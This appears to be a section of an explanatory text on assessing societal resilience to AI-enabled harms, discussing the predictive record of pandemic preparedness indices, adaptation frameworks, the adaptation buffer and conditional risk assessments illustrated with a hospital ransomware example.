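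The relationship between index scores and deaths also depends on when it is measured. Among the European countries Goldschmidt studied, the correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Higher scores therefore went with more deaths at first, but with fewer by the second summer.

The favourable result is also fragile. Nobody has a full count of excess deaths for countries that register few of them, so researchers have to model the missing ones. Ledesma and colleagues repeated their 2023 analysis with two other sets of estimates:

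| Source of death estimates | Change in ratio for each 5 points on the index |
|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 |
| WHO | +0.07 |
| The Economist | +0.01 |

Neither of the last two figures differs reliably from zero. The researchers point out that WHO and The Economist rely more on reported deaths, which poorer countries undercount, and this is a fair reason to use IHME's figures. But IHME fills gaps in the data partly from other characteristics of each country. If those characteristics resemble the ones in the index, some of the link could come from IHME's model rather than from actual deaths.

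After the income adjustment, the overall index also narrowly missed the 2023 study's cut-off for statistical significance. Because the study tested 57 measures, it set a strict cut-off of 0.0009 for the p-value, the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance if none existed, and the overall index had a p-value of 0.0015. The risk environment passed easily and was the only category whose link held with all three sets of death estimates. The GHS Index website lists researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, among those who carried out the study, though they published the two unfavourable checks.

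In the newest test, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the modelling by comparing 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. They conclude that the index mostly reflects a country's general capacity, such as stable institutions and money, and poorly predicts which of two similar countries will do better. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect, so the weaker link does not show that preparation is useless. Within the index, early detection and the risk environment had the clearest links with lower mortality in 2021.

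An assessor therefore cannot convert a preparedness score into *u*, the share of harm that a response fails to prevent, and the United States shows one reason why. It ranked first on the index but only 30th of 57 high-income countries for its risk environment, and 41st for its age-corrected death ratio. It had laboratories and plans, but states adopted different rules and early regulations slowed the rollout of tests. Bollyky and colleagues add that the designers of these schemes meant them to find gaps, not to predict deaths. The schemes are probably better at finding gaps than at predicting deaths.

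### From an AI capability to its harm

AI has had no equivalent of COVID-19 that would let researchers compare scores with outcomes. Those studying society's response to AI have so far mostly tried to describe what there is to measure.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking the capability's existence and current spread as given. The paper traces harm through five stages. Its main example is spear phishing, in which criminals write convincing messages to particular people, in this case employees of an arms manufacturer.

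| Stage | What happens | What people can do before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a capable language model | Leave out or limit the dangerous ability |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Release it in stages or only through the company's servers |
| Use | They write tailored emails to the manufacturer's staff | *Avoid:* hide staff contact details, prosecute offenders |
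| Initial harm | An employee lets them into secret files | *Defend:* train staff, restrict who can open the files |
| Impact | A foreign government buys the files and copies a weapon | *Remedy:* plant false documents among the real ones |

Measures at the first two stages change the capability or who has it. Measures at the other three stages are forms of adaptation, and they matter more as models become cheaper to build.

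Because the stages follow one another, modest measures at each stage can combine to have a large effect. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million. If avoidance cuts attempts to 80, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the total falls to $2 million (80 × 0.05 × $500,000). This calculation assumes that attackers do not change their methods in response, but real attackers may well do so.

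The same scheme covers unintended harm. If institutions hand important decisions to AI systems, regulators can restrict automation in the riskiest fields (avoid), require a person to approve major decisions (defend) and remove systems that make bad decisions (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work.

They also describe adaptation as a cycle with three steps:

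1. Identify and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice, measure the results and start again.

They call a society resilient if it is good at repeating this cycle. On that definition, a count of hospital beds or security staff measures only part of resilience, and an assessor should also measure how many months pass between the first warning and a working response. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood, so knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee a quick response. Response times are also easier to check than most capacities. How quickly Uganda opened its isolation unit is better evidence of its readiness for Ebola than a national score.

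### The adaptation buffer

A society can run this cycle before a new capability becomes common, if it starts early enough. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the time available for this the *adaptation buffer* in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer begins when a capability first appears, usually in an expensive model from a leading company, and ends when almost anyone can get it. Toner argued that governments should use this period to strengthen defences, because they cannot expect to permanently stop the capability from spreading.

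The comparison that matters is between the buffer and the time that defenders need:

**unprotected period = time needed to adapt − adaptation buffer**

If the result is negative, the defences are ready first. The same buffer can be long enough for some defenders, such as browser makers after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, and useless to others, such as hospitals.

The rate at which costs fall gives a rough estimate of how long a buffer lasts. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, offered the same performance for about a tenth of the price. Suppose a new capability first costs $100 million and becomes widely available once it costs $1 million. If costs fall tenfold every two years, the buffer lasts four years, and if they fall tenfold every year, it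 lasts two. Defenders who need three years would finish a year early in the first case and a year late in the second.

These estimates are easy to get wrong. The buffer ends at once if someone steals the model or its developer publishes the parameters. Defenders may also have less time than the full buffer, because they can't start preparing until someone tells them the capability exists. A company that keeps a discovery secret for six months may delay attackers, but defenders also lose six months of preparation unless the company warns them privately.

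### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

To learn whether a country could adapt in time, an assessor needs something to measure. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, sorts possible indicators into three categories:

- *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor health, weak public services or heavy reliance on digital services.
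- *Coping capacity* covers the resources for dealing with a shock straight away, including emergency services, drug stockpiles and how quickly organisations install software fixes.
- *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, among them DNA screening rules, training for security specialists and the protection of power and water systems.

Assessors would fill in the indicators separately for each danger. The prototype has one set of indicators for cyberattacks and another for biological and chemical attacks. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that an AI company could use the results to decide where a release needs stronger safeguards, and a government could use them to decide what to fund. They considered a set for loss of control over AI but thought the necessary definitions were not yet developed enough.

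A trial of the prototype on Australia shows how hard such figures are to interpret, because the country's rankings look better than the direct measurements. Australia ranked fifth in the world for healthcare capacity on the Global Health Security Index, with a score of 72.2%, but it had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier, but only 15% of the country's government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

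Other indicators can be ambiguous. About 31% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. Criminals may attack Australian firms more often, or the firms may be better at noticing attacks. Better detection also made well-prepared countries look bad early in the pandemic. Some indicators are weak, such as the number of software developers on GitHub as a proxy for the number of security professionals. Others provide little information once a country reaches the top score. Australia scored 100% for its epidemiology workforce because it had at least one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people, but that standard doesn't measure whether there would be enough of them in a large epidemic.

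The biggest gap, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, is the lack of a baseline. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable results from other countries, so they could not judge whether Australia was prepared. They felt able to name only areas for improvement, including stockpiles, screening of purchases that could help make weapons, and government cybersecurity. Concordia AI and Z.AI's release framework also lacks a baseline.

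Testing a country against specific scenarios is a better baseline than ranking it against others, because even the best-prepared country may be unprepared. Australia, for example, has about 27 million people and 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000, or some 67,500 beds. If 90% are occupied, 6,750 are free. That is plenty for an attack that puts 1,000 people in hospital, but far too few for one that injures 20,000. An assessor can then report which attacks the country could handle, instead of whether it is "resilient". Even this count overstates capacity if the free beds are in the wrong city, as they were in Congo.

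Much of the Australian health data also comes from the 2021 Global Health Security Index, so the framework inherits the index's mixed record against COVID-19. The framework's vulnerability category does include government effectiveness and other political conditions, which were more reliably linked with lower mortality. An assessor who has to choose between indicators could reasonably give these more weight for a pandemic. There is no evidence yet on which indicators matter most for a cyberattack.

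### What companies add to resilience

Companies also affect how well a society can respond, because they decide how much their AI systems may do alone and whether customers can stop them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to measure this for companies that deploy AI agents, keeping the three categories but using 16 new indicators. The vulnerability indicators include how widely a company has deployed its agents and how much authority they have. Those for coping capacity include tools for halting an agent, records of what it did and procedures for repairing the damage. Those for adaptive capacity include outside testing and public reports of incidents.

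The researchers tested the indicators on Microsoft by searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages. The documents covered the indicators best where resilience also benefits the business, as with security products and controls on an agent's identity and permissions. Coverage was weakest on commitments that could cost the company money or embarrass it, such as an obligation to shut systems down in an emergency, help for people harmed by an error, and disclosure of incidents. Many high-risk uses led to an internal notification rather than a ban.

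The method measures what a company discloses, which may differ a good deal from what it does. A firm could have an excellent shutdown procedure that it has never published, or publish one that its engineers ignore. Simons and colleagues accept this and do not present the result as a score. They rightly suggest that later work compare companies' indicators with databases of AI incidents to learn whether better coverage goes with fewer or less serious failures. Until someone does so, the indicators remain plausible but untested, as the Global Health Security Index was in 2019.

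### Untested measures and models

The same is true of most proposals for resilience to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ends its chapter on risk management with a section on societal resilience. According to Simons and colleagues, the report treats resilience as an area for further investigation and warns that individual organisations tend to invest too little in it, because the benefits go mostly to others. Governments are still deciding which measures to fund and how to evaluate them. An assessor who counts an untested measure as protection may set *u* far too low.

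Better calculations would not solve this. Experts at the risk-modelling workshop that Jackson and colleagues described in September 2026 left several problems open, three of which directly concern response capacity.

Most models represent one likely attack against a fixed set of assumed defences, although both attacks and defences keep changing. Modellers can include these changes, but each one requires more estimates that nobody can make with confidence.

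Most current models treat their inputs as independent, but failures tend to occur together. An organisation that installs fixes late probably also neglects its backups, so multiplying the two failure rates underestimates how often both fail. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 inputs has 45.

Nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe against past outcomes, the way insurers check flood models against records of floods, and waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of the model. Participants proposed partial checks instead, such as comparing one step of a model with a trial on volunteers, or varying each input to see which ones change the result. These checks can expose a bad model, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

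How much differences between models' estimates matter depends on the decision. Two models' estimates of yearly damage may differ tenfold while both show that faster repairs would help more than extra staff training. That comparison is enough to guide spending, but not to decide whether a release stays under a fixed limit on harm. Participants thought many current models cover only some of the possible scenarios and therefore produce something closer to a minimum than a full estimate.

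### Stating a conditional assessment

An assessor who cannot measure response capacity well can still state exactly what the assessment assumes about it. Workshop participants wanted modellers to record the assumption behind each number, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. They did not agree on how often to update a model, but generally thought that important new evidence should trigger an update, whatever the calendar says. Applied to response capacity, these ideas lead to an assessment with four parts:

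1. *The countermeasures assumed.* The assessor names each one, with the share of people or machines it reaches and the evidence for that share.
2. *The place and date.* The result applies to one country, region or organisation at one time.
3. *The range if they fail.* The assessor recalculates the harm with each countermeasure failing alone and then with all of them failing together.
4. *The events that require a new assessment.* The assessor lists these in advance, so that nobody has to argue later about whether a change is big enough.

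Suppose a health ministry wants to assess an AI model that anyone can download. The model can help criminals break into a records system used by all 200 of the country's hospitals and lock the files. The ministry estimates that the model raises the yearly chance of a nationwide attack by 20 percentage points. A fix exists, and 90% of hospitals have installed it. Of the 20 that have not, 80% have backups that would restore normal service in 3 days, and the rest would need 30. In an attack, these 20 hospitals would lose a combined 20 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 30) = 168 days of normal service, so the model adds an expected loss of about 34 days a year.

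| Condition | Hospitals exposed | Days lost per attack | Added days lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countermeasures work as assumed | 20 | 168 | 34 |
| Only 50% have really installed the fix | 100 | 840 | 168 |
| Attackers destroy every backup | 20 | 600 | 120 |
| Both failures happen | 100 | 3,000 | 600 |

The ministry would report that, as of 1 March 2027, the model adds about 34 lost days a year in this country if the fix has reached 90% of hospitals and most backups work. It would add that the figure could reach 600 if both assumptions are wrong, and that they could well be wrong together. Losses could exceed even 600 days, because criminals might find a second flaw that has no fix.

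It would also list the events that require a new assessment: an audit that finds that fewer than 80% of hospitals have installed the fix, a model that can defeat the backups, a successful attack on any hospital, or a drill in which backups fail. If a drill in June showed that only half of the exposed hospitals could restore their records in 3 days, the estimate would rise from 34 days to 66, even if the AI model had not changed. A neighbouring country could reuse the ministry's tests of the model, but it would have to count its own fixes and backups.
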